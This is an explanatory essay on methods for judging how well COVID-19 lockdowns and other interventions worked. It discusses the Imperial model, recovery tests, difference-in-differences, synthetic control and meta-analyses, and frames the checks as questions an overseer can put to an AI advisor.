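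The reply makes a good case that lockdown's lead does not come from the extra parameter alone. But the stability of the results when a country is left out is weaker evidence than it looks. The extra parameter already limits Sweden's influence on the shared effects, so it is unsurprising that removing Sweden changes little. The other ten countries all introduced the same measures in the same few weeks. If the assumed delay is three days too short, it is too short in all of them, so leaving one out will not reveal the error.

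Lewis's calculations connect the two problems. Under the model's own assumptions, he put the chance of an extra effect as large as Sweden's at about 1 in 2,000. Adding three days of delay reduced the extra effect needed to fit Sweden from 1.27 to about 0.4. Such a poor fit suggests the assumptions may be wrong, so an overseer should ask an AI advisor which cases its model fits worst and what it added to fit them.

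Some later studies estimate the overall effect of sets of measures instead of estimating each measure's effect separately. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) do this in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*. The overall effect is what the data can determine best, but a minister can't use it to decide which measure to drop.

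### A world in which nobody reacts

The dispute over lockdown and the events ban hardly affects the figure of 3.1 million deaths, because that figure depends on the measures' combined effect. To calculate it, Flaxman and colleagues reran the fitted model with R held at its starting value until 4 May, as if no government had acted and nobody had changed their behaviour.

In that run, about 3.2 million people die. The model's fatality rate averages slightly over 1%, so this implies roughly 300 million infections among the 375 million people in the 11 countries. The estimate of lives saved is therefore close to the result of assuming that most people catch the virus and multiplying their number by the fatality rate. Its interval is fairly narrow, probably because once most people are infected, the number of deaths is about the same whether R was 3.5 or 4.

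It is very hard to believe that people would have gone on meeting as usual while millions died. Flaxman and colleagues call this baseline "illustrative only". They write that R would have fallen even without government action, so the model overestimates deaths in that scenario. They also mention an error in the other direction, because the model leaves out the rise in the fatality rate that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused. But Lewis quotes Flaxman as saying in Imperial's press release, without the caveat that the baseline was illustrative, that the measures had "saved about 3.1 million lives".

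Voluntary caution raises the same difficulty as the events ban in the two-measure example. Suppose people become frightened a day or two before the lockdown, and R falls from 3.8 to 0.8. Fear alone might have brought R to 3.6 or to 1.7, and the deaths would look much the same. The Imperial model is built to estimate how much each of two measures contributed, but it sets the effect of fear to zero and attributes the whole 1.56 to governments.

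Lewis objects that the model was therefore bound to find that interventions caused the fall, as do Soltesz and his colleagues. Bong and colleagues similarly assume that R changes only through the interventions when they prove that a restricted version of the model is identified. They consider this reasonable over a short period. It seems reasonable to ignore immunity, which builds up slowly, but much less reasonable to ignore fear in March 2020.

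The assumption matters because infections multiply. Most of the deaths up to 4 May came from infections before about mid-April, roughly four rounds of infection after the middle of March. Leaving immunity aside, four rounds multiply new infections by 209 if R stays at 3.8. If voluntary caution had brought R down to 2, new infections would have multiplied by 16, and at 1.2 they would have only doubled. If caution had brought R below 1, infections would have fallen without any policy, though perhaps more slowly than with one.

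Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. We can't tell from Sweden, because its government also gave advice and banned large gatherings. In US data, *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* found that methods without an explicit comparison group tend to overestimate the effects of interventions, because people were changing their behaviour at the same time.

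People's movements may reflect their caution. In *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (2020), researchers from the Imperial group added movement data for the same 11 countries, and lockdown still had the largest estimated effect. But the dates of the measures alone predicted average movement with a correlation of over 85%. Movement fell when the measures came in, so the data do not show whether people stayed at home because of the lockdown order or out of fear. The researchers acknowledge that unobserved changes in behaviour may confound the estimates, and describe a principled causal analysis as beyond the paper's scope.

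The 3.1 million is best read as a comparison with a world in which nobody reacted. It is probably much too high as an estimate of what government policy achieved by 4 May, but the size of the error can't be determined from these data. An AI advisor that offers such a figure should state the R it assumes for each week without the policy, and recalculate the figure for several lower values.

### Planting a known answer

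An overseer who cannot check the claim can ask for a recovery test of the method used to produce it. The analyst simulates data with a known effect, runs the method on only the part of the data that would be available in reality, and checks whether it recovers that effect.

Flaxman and his co-authors included such a test in their reply. They simulated epidemics in all 11 countries and kept the real dates of the measures, so that any problem caused by the close spacing would also arise in the simulation. They gave one measure a strong effect, a reduction in R of 59% on average, and each of the others an effect of about 5%. They also added a hidden measure that began at a random time and differed between countries, with an average effect of 27%, to represent things like spontaneous caution. Then they fitted the published model, leaving out the hidden measure. They did this 20 times with lockdown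 as the strong measure, 20 times with school closure and 20 times with self-isolation.

The estimates agreed with the planted effects, which is evidence against the explanation that Soltesz and his colleagues proposed. If the model always attributed the effect to the last measure, it would have attributed it to lockdown even when school closure or self-isolation was the strong measure. The agreement also shows that the model can find one dominant measure despite the dates.

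However, the simulations made the test easier for the model in several ways. Each simulated world had a single strong measure, which is the pattern the prior favours, so the test does not show what the model would estimate if two measures had equal effects. The simulations also used the model's own delay from infection to death, so they could not reveal the three-day error that worried Lewis. Finally, the hidden measure began at random times, whereas fear in March 2020 probably rose just as governments were acting. That timing makes fear far harder to separate from policy than something that happens early in one country and late in another.

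An AI advisor should therefore run the test in worlds where its method might fail. For this model, the overseer could ask for at least four:

- two measures with equal effects, a day or two apart;
- a delay from infection to death that is three days longer than the method assumes;
- voluntary caution that begins in the same week as the lockdown in every country;
- the same caution, with a lockdown that has no effect at all.

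The last of these is probably the most useful. If the method reports a large effect for a lockdown that did nothing, then a large effect in the real data is weak evidence that the real lockdown worked. The advisor should report how often its 95% intervals contained the planted value, and how wide they were. When the data can't separate two causes, a good method gives a wide interval, and an overseer should count the wide interval as a pass.

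This is much easier to ask for when an AI system does the work, since it can write the simulation as well as the analysis. It is also more necessary, because the code itself may be wrong. In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) had an AI system write programs for fitting Bayesian models. When they switched off the system's own checks during generation, only 28 of 80 programs passed those checks afterwards. With the checks on, the system produced a valid program for all 136 models in the benchmark.

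Zou and colleagues warn that a program can pass those checks and still contain silent errors, and they advise checking it against established software, where feasible, before using it to confirm a finding. They also note that weak identification is still hard to diagnose automatically because it can produce the same warning signs as a bug. The overseer should therefore not accept an advisor's statement that its software reported no problems as evidence that the data identify the effect.

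A good result is not conclusive either. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for such analyses, notes that failing a calibration check on simulated data reveals a problem, but passing one does not certify that the results are correct. A recovery test starts from a world that the analyst built, and it can show that the method would find a strong lockdown effect if a world like that had one. The overseer wants to reason in the opposite direction, from the method's finding to the cause, but a different world, with more fear and a weaker lockdown effect, might have produced the same deaths. Flaxman and his co-authors accept that their test does not justify this reverse inference. They write that researchers need additional evidence to choose between such explanations, for example about how well the individual measures work.

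## Would another reasonable method give another answer?

Flaxman and his co-authors used their own model to simulate the epidemics in their recovery test. An overseer can also check whether a different model leads to the same conclusion from the real data. In *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) tried three models on the original 11 European countries plus Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal. In the first model, lockdown was the most effective measure in the original 11 countries. In the second it had little or no benefit, and in the third it had no consistent effect.

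### Three models of the same deaths

The three models differ in what can make R change.

In the measures model, which Flaxman and colleagues published, R changes only on the dates of official measures. The movement model, which the Imperial team had built for US states, leaves the measures out. Its R depends on Google's data on how much people moved around, plus a random component that can shift R from week to week. The combined model includes both movement and measures. The Imperial team had suggested a version with lockdown as the only measure, and Chin and colleagues added the others.

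The movement model has no lockdown effect to report, so Chin and colleagues looked at what R already was when each lockdown began. Their preprint, *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19* (2020), gives these estimates from data up to 5 May:

| Country | Measures model, day before lockdown | Measures model, at lockdown | Movement model, at lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
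| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

In the movement model, R was already below 1 in four of the ten countries that locked down, and between 1.0 and 1.3 in three more. "Little or no benefit" is a fair summary for those seven countries, but not for Belgium. The two models give very different histories of R, but both fit the daily deaths about equally well by eye.

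The combined model's estimate is less precise than "no consistent effect" suggests. With data up to 5 May, the 95% interval for its lockdown coefficient runs from −0.23 to 4.25, which would mean anything from an 11% rise in R to a 97% cut if nothing else had changed. With data up to 12 July, the interval narrows to a cut of between 11% and 61%, which is statistically significant. Chin and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from this model, because the measures may affect movement in complicated ways.

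In their preprint, they concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown "appear grossly exaggerated". In the published abstract, they instead called the effects "uncertain and highly model dependent", which the results of the three models support much better.

### Why the best fit does not settle it

Chin and colleagues also scored the models with information criteria, which combine how well a model predicts the data with a penalty for flexibility. Lower scores are better. On one criterion, using data up to 5 May, the measures model scored 5,658, the combined model 5,634 and the movement model 5,627. The movement model also had smaller errors in daily deaths in eight of the original 11 countries, though not in the UK, Germany or Norway.

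This is good evidence that the measures model describes the course of R too crudely, but much weaker evidence about the effect of lockdowns. Like a holdout test, the scores cover only the policies that governments adopted. Also, if an order keeps people at home, its effect appears in the movement model as an effect of movement. Similarly, the gas a boiler burns may predict the temperature of a house better than the thermostat setting does, even though the thermostat controls the boiler.

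The fall in R before lockdown suggests that something else had lowered it, unless the model spread a sudden fall over the preceding days. But it doesn't show what would have happened next without a lockdown. Even if most of the fall in R came before the lockdown, the rest could have mattered a great deal. If British R would have stayed at 1.11 without an order and fell to 0.68 with one, then after eight rounds of infection, new cases would have more than doubled without the order and fallen to about 5% of their starting level with it.

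The best fit to the data can be badly misleading. StopptCOVID, an evaluation for the German government by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, chose the delay between a measure and its effect by searching for the best fit. *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects* (Müller, Padberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best-fitting delay was minus one day, which puts the effect before the measure. The evaluation dated most cases by when symptoms began, which is days after infection, so a real effect should have appeared several days after the measure. One possible explanation is that people became more careful before the rules took effect.

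### Comparing changes in two places

Many economists avoid epidemic models and compare places instead. In difference-in-differences, the analyst measures how much an outcome changed in a place with the policy and subtracts the change in a place without it. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus (2020), in *Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies*, illustrate this with Madrid, which locked down ten days before Liverpool:

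effect = (Madrid after − Madrid before) − (Liverpool after − Liverpool before)

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the cities. The remainder is the effect of the lockdown if, without it, cases in Madrid would have changed by the same amount as in Liverpool. This condition is called the parallel trends assumption.

Difference-in-differences can easily give a wrong answer when cases grow exponentially. Suppose new weekly cases double every week in two regions, and one of them adopts a policy that does nothing. Over two weeks, cases rise from 200 to 800 in the region with the policy and from 100 to 400 in the other. The increases are 600 and 300, so the estimated effect of the policy is 300 extra cases, when the true effect is zero. This kind of error is likely in practice because governments tend to act first where the outbreak is worst.

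Analysts can compare growth factors instead, which usually means taking logarithms. In the example, both regions grow fourfold, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. But the choice of scale can then decide the answer. Callaway and Li (2021), in *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic*, report average cumulative cases per million people in 16 US states that ordered people to stay at home between 24 and 28 March 2020, and in ten states that issued no such order that spring:

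| | 21 March | 11 April | Increase | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with orders | 82.4 | 944.1 | 861.7 | 11.5 |
| States without orders | 52.3 | 807.0 | 754.7 | 15.4 |

Comparing the increases in cases implies that the orders added 107 cases per million. If we compare growth factors instead, the states with orders would have reached about 1,271 cases per million without them, so the orders prevented 327 per million, or 26%. Both calculations use the same states, dates and case counts. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus note that trends that are parallel in counts generally can't also be parallel in logarithms, so at most one of these answers is likely to be right.

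Both may be wrong. Between 14 and 21 March, before the orders, cases grew by a factor of 5.4 in the states that later issued them and 4.3 in the others. If that gap in growth would have lasted another three weeks without the orders, they prevented about 63% of cases. If cases in the states with orders would instead have grown by a factor about 9% smaller each week than in the others, the orders prevented nothing. *Bayesian Sensitivity Analyses for Policy Evaluation with Difference-in-Differences* (2025) does this kind of calculation systematically, by adding a term for how far the trends depart from parallel in each period. An AI advisor should be able to state how large a departure would remove the effect it claims.

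### Why the usual check fails

Nobody can observe whether trends would have stayed parallel without the policy, so analysts check whether they were parallel before it. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to common design problems, calls this a minimal requirement and warns that it guarantees nothing about later trends.

The check is especially weak at the start of an epidemic. Two cases and four cases look alike on a chart, but after ten doublings they become 2,048 and 4,096. *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Models for Policy Evaluation* (Gauthier, 2021) adds that early trends that run parallel without overlapping can be a bad sign, because they indicate that the virus spreads at different rates in the two places.

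Callaway and Li ran four common versions of the analysis on the US orders, using either counts or logarithms, with or without a separate straight-line trend for each state. The orders appeared to increase cases in the two versions without state trends and to reduce cases in the two with them, by a large amount in the logarithmic version. All four versions passed the check on the period before the orders, so an analyst could not have used that check to choose among them.

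More data would not have helped, because it would have made the estimate more precise without making it less biased. Callaway and Li also simulated a policy with no effect, with the virus arriving earlier in places that would later adopt it. A sound test at the usual threshold should find a false effect about 5% of the time. Difference-in-differences found one in 44% of simulations with 250 places and in 95% with 1,000 places.

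Each choice of outcome implies an assumption about how the disease spreads. Feng and Bilinski (2024), in *Parallel Trends in an Unparalleled Pandemic*, derived these assumptions for an epidemic in which few people are immune. Counts require both groups to start with the same number of infections and have the same rates of transmission. The logarithm of counts allows different starting numbers but still requires the same growth. The logarithm of R allows the groups to differ in how fast the virus spreads, as long as the ratio between them stays constant. Of the 29 difference-in-differences papers on COVID-19 they reviewed from leading journals, 17 used counts or rates, which have the strictest requirements, and more than 85% gave no specific epidemiological reason for their choice.

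Callaway and Li prefer to compare places that had similar numbers of infected and susceptible people just before the policy. In their simulations this rarely produced a false effect, and in the US data the estimated reductions in cases were fairly small. But the simulated places differed only in when the virus arrived, which this method corrects for. Two real states with equal case counts can still differ in how crowded they are or how frightened their residents are.

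Policies introduced together and travel between places cause problems whichever scale is used. Madrid closed schools the day before its lockdown and Liverpool did not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the lockdown from that of the school closures. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus also mention the 3,000 football fans who travelled from Spain to Liverpool on 11 March. If a lockdown in Madrid also reduces infections in Liverpool, subtracting Liverpool's change removes part of the lockdown's effect from the estimate.

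### A Sweden with a lockdown

When no single place is a good comparison, an analyst can use the synthetic control method, which compares the place of interest with a weighted average of several others. The weights make the average resemble that place before the policy. Friedson and colleagues used this method to study California's stay-at-home order of 19 March 2020. Their "synthetic California" combined states that acted at least five days later or not at all, as van Basshuysen and White explain. Real California had 125.5 to 219.7 fewer cases per 100,000 people than the synthetic one, depending on the combination.

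Critics objected that in one version, deaths began to differ within about a week of the order, too soon for the order to have caused the difference. Van Basshuysen and White reply that another version forces deaths to match for the first 13 days, and a gap still opens later. They also suggest that people may have begun distancing before the order. That could explain the early gap, but it would also mean that the order did not cause it.

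For Sweden, researchers reversed the method, averaging countries that did lock down to estimate what a lockdown would have done. The first version of a paper by the economists Benjamin Born, Alexander Dietrich and Gernot Müller, *Do Lockdowns Work? A Counterfactual for Sweden* (May 2020), found no systematic difference in infections between Sweden and this average, which suggested that a lockdown would not have helped much. The published version, *The lockdown effect* (2021), covers a longer period and concludes that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced infections by about 75% and deaths by about 38%, with the effect taking three to four weeks to appear. Sang-Wook Cho's *Quantifying the impact of nonpharmaceutical interventions during the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) also estimated almost 75% fewer infections, with a lag of around five weeks, and an excess mortality rate 25 percentage points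 lower.

The two figures of 75% do not independently confirm each other, because both studies apply the same method to much the same countries and case counts. Sweden also expanded testing in the summer of 2020, which probably inflated its recorded infections relative to the spring, so the estimates for deaths are more informative. The reversal by Born and his co-authors is a reason to be cautious about early answers, since an analysis that finds no effect after a few weeks may have been done too soon.

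### Strict countries, mild countries and local borders

Bendavid, Oh and colleagues (2021) used Sweden differently in *Assessing mandatory stay-at-home and business closure effects*. They estimated how much case growth slowed after all measures were introduced in eight countries with mandatory stay-at-home orders and business closures. They then subtracted the slowdown in Sweden or South Korea, which had milder measures, and attributed the remainder to the stricter ones. They found no clear, significant benefit in any of the 16 comparisons.

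Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, asked two of the Imperial researchers about the study in a blog post, *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* Flaxman replied that people often treat a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence of no effect. The study's intervals partly support his point. They excluded a fall of 15 percentage points in the daily growth of cases in 11 comparisons but not in the other five. A fall of that size would reduce new cases by almost 90% within two weeks. The comparison of France with Sweden was more informative because its interval allowed a fall of at most 5 points, though even that would halve new cases in two weeks.

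Samir Bhatt, Flaxman's colleague, objected to the use of case counts because South Korea tested widely from the start, whereas the UK mostly tested suspected hospital cases. British cases were therefore recorded later in the illness. He also criticised the study for not acknowledging that governments had introduced their measures close together, but that criticism also applies to the Imperial model. Flaxman added that the effects of later lockdowns, such as Ireland's, were visible to the naked eye. That observation is weak support, for the reasons Wood and colleagues give about cases falling after any lockdown.

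Gelman was very sceptical that lockdowns have no effect, but he thought the question needed a comparison: "there's an effect of lockdown compared to the alternative." If people are already staying at home, a lockdown order may add little.

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson measured how much US lockdown orders added to the fall in customer visits to businesses. Using mobile phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses, they compared places in the same commuting zone but on opposite sides of a state or county border, where the rules differed. People on both sides shared a local economy and probably much of the same news. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Visits began to fall before the orders and fell more where more people had died of COVID-19.

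Callaway and Li's figures are consistent with this. By 28 March, trips to shops and recreation had fallen by 44.5% in the ten states without orders and by 53.5% in the states that acted first. But visits to businesses don't measure infections, and the orders may have reduced other contacts more. People on the side without an order may also have stayed at home because of the order across the border, in which case 7 points is too low.

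### How far the imagined case lies from the recorded ones

In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng propose a way to check, before fitting any model, whether an answer is likely to depend on which model is chosen. They treat each recorded case as a point whose coordinates are the characteristics used in the analysis, then draw the smallest boundary without dents that contains all the points, called the convex hull. If the imagined case lies outside the hull, the analyst is extrapolating rather than filling a gap between known cases, and models that agree about the recorded cases can disagree widely about the imagined one.

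In the example with an events ban and a lockdown, if every country on record had neither measure (0, 0) or both (1, 1), the boundary is the line between those two points. A lockdown without an events ban, at (0, 1), lies off that line, even though the record contains lockdowns and countries without events bans. This is why R under lockdown alone could be 0.85 in one version and 1.7 in the other, while both fitted the same deaths.

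King and Zeng applied the test to an influential study of whether United Nations peacekeeping helps countries after civil wars. Every counterfactual in that study lay outside the boundary. They then made one small change to the published model by letting the effect of peacekeeping depend on another variable. The new model fitted the recorded wars about as well as the old one but produced very different estimates of what peacekeeping would have achieved.

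An overseer could apply the test to GABLE's claim about France by asking whether any country kept rules like France's October ones while its hospitals were filling up as quickly. Synthetic control has a version of the test built in. Its weights are positive and add up to one, so the weighted average always lies within the range spanned by the contributing countries. If Sweden lies outside that range, the average will be a poor match for Sweden before the policy.

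The test covers only the characteristics someone has listed, so an imagined case can pass it and still differ from the recorded cases in something important, such as fear. If the list is long, nearly every imagined case fails. King and Zeng therefore also measure how many recorded cases are close to the imagined one, which is probably more useful to an overseer than a pass or fail.

### Does pooling the studies help?

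Reviewers who combine conflicting studies have to decide which ones to include. In *The methodologies to assess the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19*, Banholzer and colleagues (2022) found that each of the meta-analyses they examined had covered a different subset of studies.

The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke published a meta-analysis of lockdowns and COVID-19 deaths in January 2022. They included studies that compared recorded deaths under different policies, and excluded synthetic control studies and epidemic models such as Flaxman's. They concluded that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 had reduced COVID-19 deaths by 0.2%, compared with a policy of recommendations alone. In the 2023 book version, *Did Lockdowns Work?*, the figure is 3.2%.

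Excluding those methods affects the result. The synthetic control studies of Sweden found large effects, and *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* found that difference-in-differences estimates were generally smaller than earlier estimates from methods without a comparison group. There are good reasons to distrust the excluded methods, but difference-in-differences also has serious problems in an epidemic.

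The result also depends on how the studies are weighted. The 0.2% is an average that gives more weight to studies with narrower intervals, and one study dominated it. The simple average of the same estimates was 7.3%. Narrow intervals are a poor guide to quality here. Müller and colleagues found that many studies get them by treating successive days as independent evidence, even though errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar.

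Critics also disputed the definition of lockdown, which covered any mandatory measure. Ferguson objected that by this definition the UK was still in lockdown in early 2022, because people who tested positive had to isolate.

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, reached a more favourable conclusion in *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2023). Its review of social distancing and lockdowns covered 338 studies, most of them observational, and looked mainly at transmission rather than deaths. The reviewers summarised the studies in words rather than calculating a single average. They found that stay-at-home orders, distancing and limits on gatherings were repeatedly associated with substantial reductions in transmission, and that stricter measures had larger effects.

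The number of studies makes this evidence look stronger than it is. According to Müller and colleagues, the reviewers rated only four of them as at least moderate in quality. Judging by their titles, one of the four is about pupils travelling to a school in Virginia and another is about fitness centres in Norway, leaving two that bear directly on national policy. Agreement among hundreds of studies does not correct any weakness they share, such as ignoring voluntary caution.

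A summary in words avoids averaging incompatible numbers, but a minister cannot learn from it how large the effect was. Another review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, also summarised its studies in words, partly because many modelling studies gave no numerical estimates with intervals.

The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to in public debate. Herby and his co-authors estimated how much compulsory measures reduced first-wave deaths compared with recommendations alone. The Royal Society asked whether measures reduced transmission. Measures could clearly reduce transmission even if making them compulsory prevented few additional deaths, which is roughly what one would expect from Goolsbee and Syverson's results. An AI advisor that cites either review should state which question it is answering.

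### Asking for rival answers

An AI advisor that analyses data can run several methods in the time a research team needs for one. The overseer should name the methods, require each to estimate the same quantity, and ask for the assumption behind each answer.

| Method | What has to be true | What the advisor could show |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic model with dated measures | Only the measures change R | The result when R can also change between those dates |
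| Difference-in-differences on counts | Cases would have risen by the same number in both groups | Infections in both groups before the policy |
| Difference-in-differences on logarithms | Cases would have grown by the same factor | How large a gap in growth would remove the effect |
| Matching on the state of the epidemic | Places with equal infections would have fared alike | The "effect" of imaginary orders in places that had none |
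| Synthetic control | The weighted average would have continued to match | The weights, and the result without the largest contributor |
| Border comparison | The two sides differ only in their rules | The result for places further from the border |

Müller and colleagues ran this check by applying nine different statistical methods to the StopptCOVID data, which had 51 variables for measures in Germany's 16 states. Most gave much wider intervals than the official evaluation. Vaccination and the seasons had the clearest effects. Restrictions in public spaces looked like the best-supported measure, but one method put their effect close to zero, and another estimated that masks and stay-at-home orders each reduced R by more than 10%.

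Even so, the nine methods are not independent, because they share the evaluation's epidemiological assumptions, including the delay of minus one day. Müller and colleagues left these assumptions unchanged to keep the comparison clean, and plan to examine them later. Any error in them affects all nine answers. An overseer should therefore ask the advisor which assumptions all its methods share, and request at least one method that doesn't rely on the most doubtful one.

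When the answers differ, the advisor should identify the assumption that causes the difference. For the US orders, one method assumed that cases would have risen by the same number, and the other assumed that they would have risen by the same factor. Epidemiologists know a good deal about how infections grow, which gives strong reason to doubt the answer that the orders increased cases.

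## Which checks work without knowing the truth?

Knowledge of how infections grow helped to choose between rival estimates for the US stay-at-home orders. When no such knowledge is available, an overseer can still test a method with several checks that don't require knowing the true effect. Each looks for a fault that a bad method would probably have, such as predicting badly for a new country or finding an effect where none is possible. Because COVID-19 came in waves, we can also compare what some of these checks suggested with later data.

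### Eight models and no true effects

*How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) compared eight models of how nine interventions affected transmission in 41 countries up to the end of May 2020. One was the default model from the group's earlier work, and another was their version of the Imperial model. The other six changed some of the assumptions. In one, the effects of interventions added up instead of multiplying, and in another, the effects differed between countries. A third applied random variation to R instead of to the growth rate. Two calculated infections with an equation like Imperial's, one from cases and deaths and the other from deaths alone. The last was the default model without random variation in transmission.

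This random variation, called transmission noise, lets infections grow faster or slower than the interventions imply, and the difference carries over into all later infections. If people start keeping their distance in a week when the government does nothing new, a model with transmission noise can treat the slowdown as unexplained, whereas a model without it has to attribute the slowdown to an intervention or to errors in the counts.

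For the holdout test, Sharma and colleagues left six countries out of the fit: Germany, Romania, Mexico, Italy, Austria and Portugal. For each country, they gave the models the dates of the interventions and the first 14 days of cases and deaths, which were needed to estimate the starting R and the size of the outbreak. The models then predicted the rest using effects estimated from other countries. This is harder than predicting the last days of an epidemic after fitting the model to its earlier days. Most studies of the time reported no holdout test.

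The second test measured sensitivity to unobserved factors, meaning influences on transmission that are missing from the data. Nobody can hide an unknown influence from a model, but the researchers could hide a known one. They removed each recorded intervention in turn and refitted the model to see how far the other estimates moved. They also added interventions from an Oxford University database. For each set of runs, the score was:

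sensitivity loss = average over interventions of (standard deviation, across the runs, of the estimated percentage reduction in R)

For example, school-closure estimates of 36%, 38% and 40% in three runs would contribute about 2 percentage points to the loss. A lower loss is better. Sharma and colleagues plotted these losses on a scale from 0 to 6 points, so the estimates typically moved little compared with the largest effects.

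The eight models had similar holdout scores but differed much more in sensitivity. Including transmission noise in a model improved both. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Robustness of Effectiveness Estimation of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Against COVID-19 Transmission* (2020), compared five models. All five predicted about equally well, but the one based on Imperial's equation gave much less stable estimates. The researchers concluded that a holdout test is not enough to choose a model. It can rule out a model that predicts badly, but good predictions don't show that the estimated effects are right.

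A low sensitivity loss isn't enough either. The additive model had the lowest loss because its effects must add up to a fixed total, so they can vary less. A model that estimated a 20% reduction for every intervention, whatever the data, would get a perfect score of zero.

Sharma and colleagues dropped the two models without transmission noise and compared the remaining six while varying the data and the assumptions about the disease. Across more than 600 runs, closing schools and universities together was consistently among the most effective interventions. Stay-at-home orders and mask mandates were among the least effective. Stricter limits on gatherings worked better than looser ones, and closing most nonessential businesses was only modestly more effective than closing just the riskiest ones.

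They called these results "remarkably robust". A summary on a co-author's website, *npi robustness* (2020), says only that "ours is a bit more robust" than the famous model. The more modest wording seems closer to the evidence. The researchers had discarded models partly because they were unstable, so agreement among the rest is less surprising. Another reason for discarding them was that transmission noise improved predictions.

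In the reviews that NeurIPS published (2020), one of the paper's peer reviewers objected that the Imperial model in the comparison differed from the published version, so its poor score may not apply to the original. The same reviewer objected to the hiding test because removing an intervention's dates leaves its effect in the data, and the model may attribute that effect to another intervention. However, the test is meant to reveal this error. A bigger weakness is that the hidden interventions may be easier to handle than the real unknowns. Sharma and colleagues accept that estimates would probably be less stable if an unobserved factor were stronger than the interventions, or more closely tied to their timing. Fear of the virus in March 2020 could well have met both conditions.

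### What 206 variations could not show

The group's best-known results are in Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, published in *Science*. They estimated that closing schools and universities reduced R by 38%, limiting gatherings to ten people by 42%, and a stay-at-home order by 13%. The 13% is the order's additional effect, because governments in the 41 countries almost always issued it when the other interventions were already in force. Flaxman and colleagues' earlier estimate of 81% for lockdown isn't directly comparable, because it included the effects of several of those other interventions.

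Brauner and colleagues found that their model could predict epidemics for up to two months in countries it had not been fitted to, with prediction intervals of about the right width. They then repeated the analysis under 206 alternative conditions. Closing schools and universities had what they called a large effect (over 35%) in 96% of the conditions, and stay-at-home orders had a small one (under 17.5%) in 96%.

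These percentages are not probabilities. Of the 206 conditions, 135 varied the assumptions about the disease or the prior distributions. Only 14 tested unobserved factors, and 5 changed the model's structure or used only cases or only deaths. The 96% therefore depends on which variations the researchers chose to run most often. An AI advisor could raise such a percentage by running thousands of variations that are unlikely to change the result.

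Another team refitted the same data with its own model. According to *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, the effects were generally smaller, but their ranking was very similar. This supports the ranking for spring 2020, although the two models have much in common.

The second wave was a harder test. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) covers 114 regions in seven European countries from August 2020 to early January 2021.

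| Intervention | Reduction in R, first wave | Reduction in R, second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Schools and universities closed | 38% (16 to 54%) | 7% (4 to 10%) |
| Strictest limit on gatherings | 42% (17 to 60%), at most ten people | 26% (18 to 32%), all gatherings banned |
| Businesses closed | 27% (−3 to 49%), most nonessential ones | 35% (29 to 41%), all types studied |
| All interventions in the study | 77% (67 to 85%) | 66% (61 to 69%) |

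The first-wave intervals are wider partly because they include differences between countries. The definitions also changed, so only large differences between the waves mean much. Strict limits on gatherings still had a substantial effect in the second wave, but limits of ten people or more did little. Sharma and colleagues write that business closures also became less effective, but their estimate of 35% is higher than the 27% in Brauner's study. The effect of closing schools and universities fell by far too much for the changed definitions to explain.

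The difference could have changed a decision. If R was 1.4 in October, a 38% reduction would have brought it to 0.87 and made the epidemic shrink, while a 7% reduction would have left it at 1.3.

Sharma and colleagues think the change was mostly real. Schools had reopened with smaller groups, better ventilation, distancing and testing, so closing them prevented fewer infections than closing an ordinary school in March. People had also become more cautious. In British surveys, the share who avoided crowded places rose from 14% at the start of March 2020 to about two-thirds from that August onwards. Immunity is an unlikely explanation, because few people had been infected and including immunity in the model made no difference. Wider testing is also unlikely to explain the change, because it would have made the first-wave effects look too small, but those effects were the larger ones.

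But part of the 38% may have been an error from the start. When a region introduced an intervention in the first wave, on average 83% of its other interventions began within the same ten-day period, compared with 23% in the second wave. The first-wave estimate for schools could therefore include the effects of other things that happened in those days. Sharma and colleagues suggest that closing schools in March also showed people how serious the epidemic was, which made them more careful. If the closures caused that caution, it is part of their effect and 38% could be right for March 2020, but if people were reacting to the news from Italy, 38% was too high even then.

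The researchers tested both sets of estimates by using them to predict how R would change when six European countries imposed or lifted interventions between January and May 2021. Predictions from first-wave effects were on average 18 percentage points too large, while those from second-wave effects were only 2 points too large. A more contagious variant was spreading at the time, which could have distorted the comparison, but the result is still good evidence that first-wave effects were a poor guide to 2021. It doesn't show whether they were right for the first wave.

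None of the 206 variations could have revealed this, because all of them used data from the same few months. An overseer should ask an AI advisor when and where it measured an effect, and what has changed since.

### Looking for effects where there should be none

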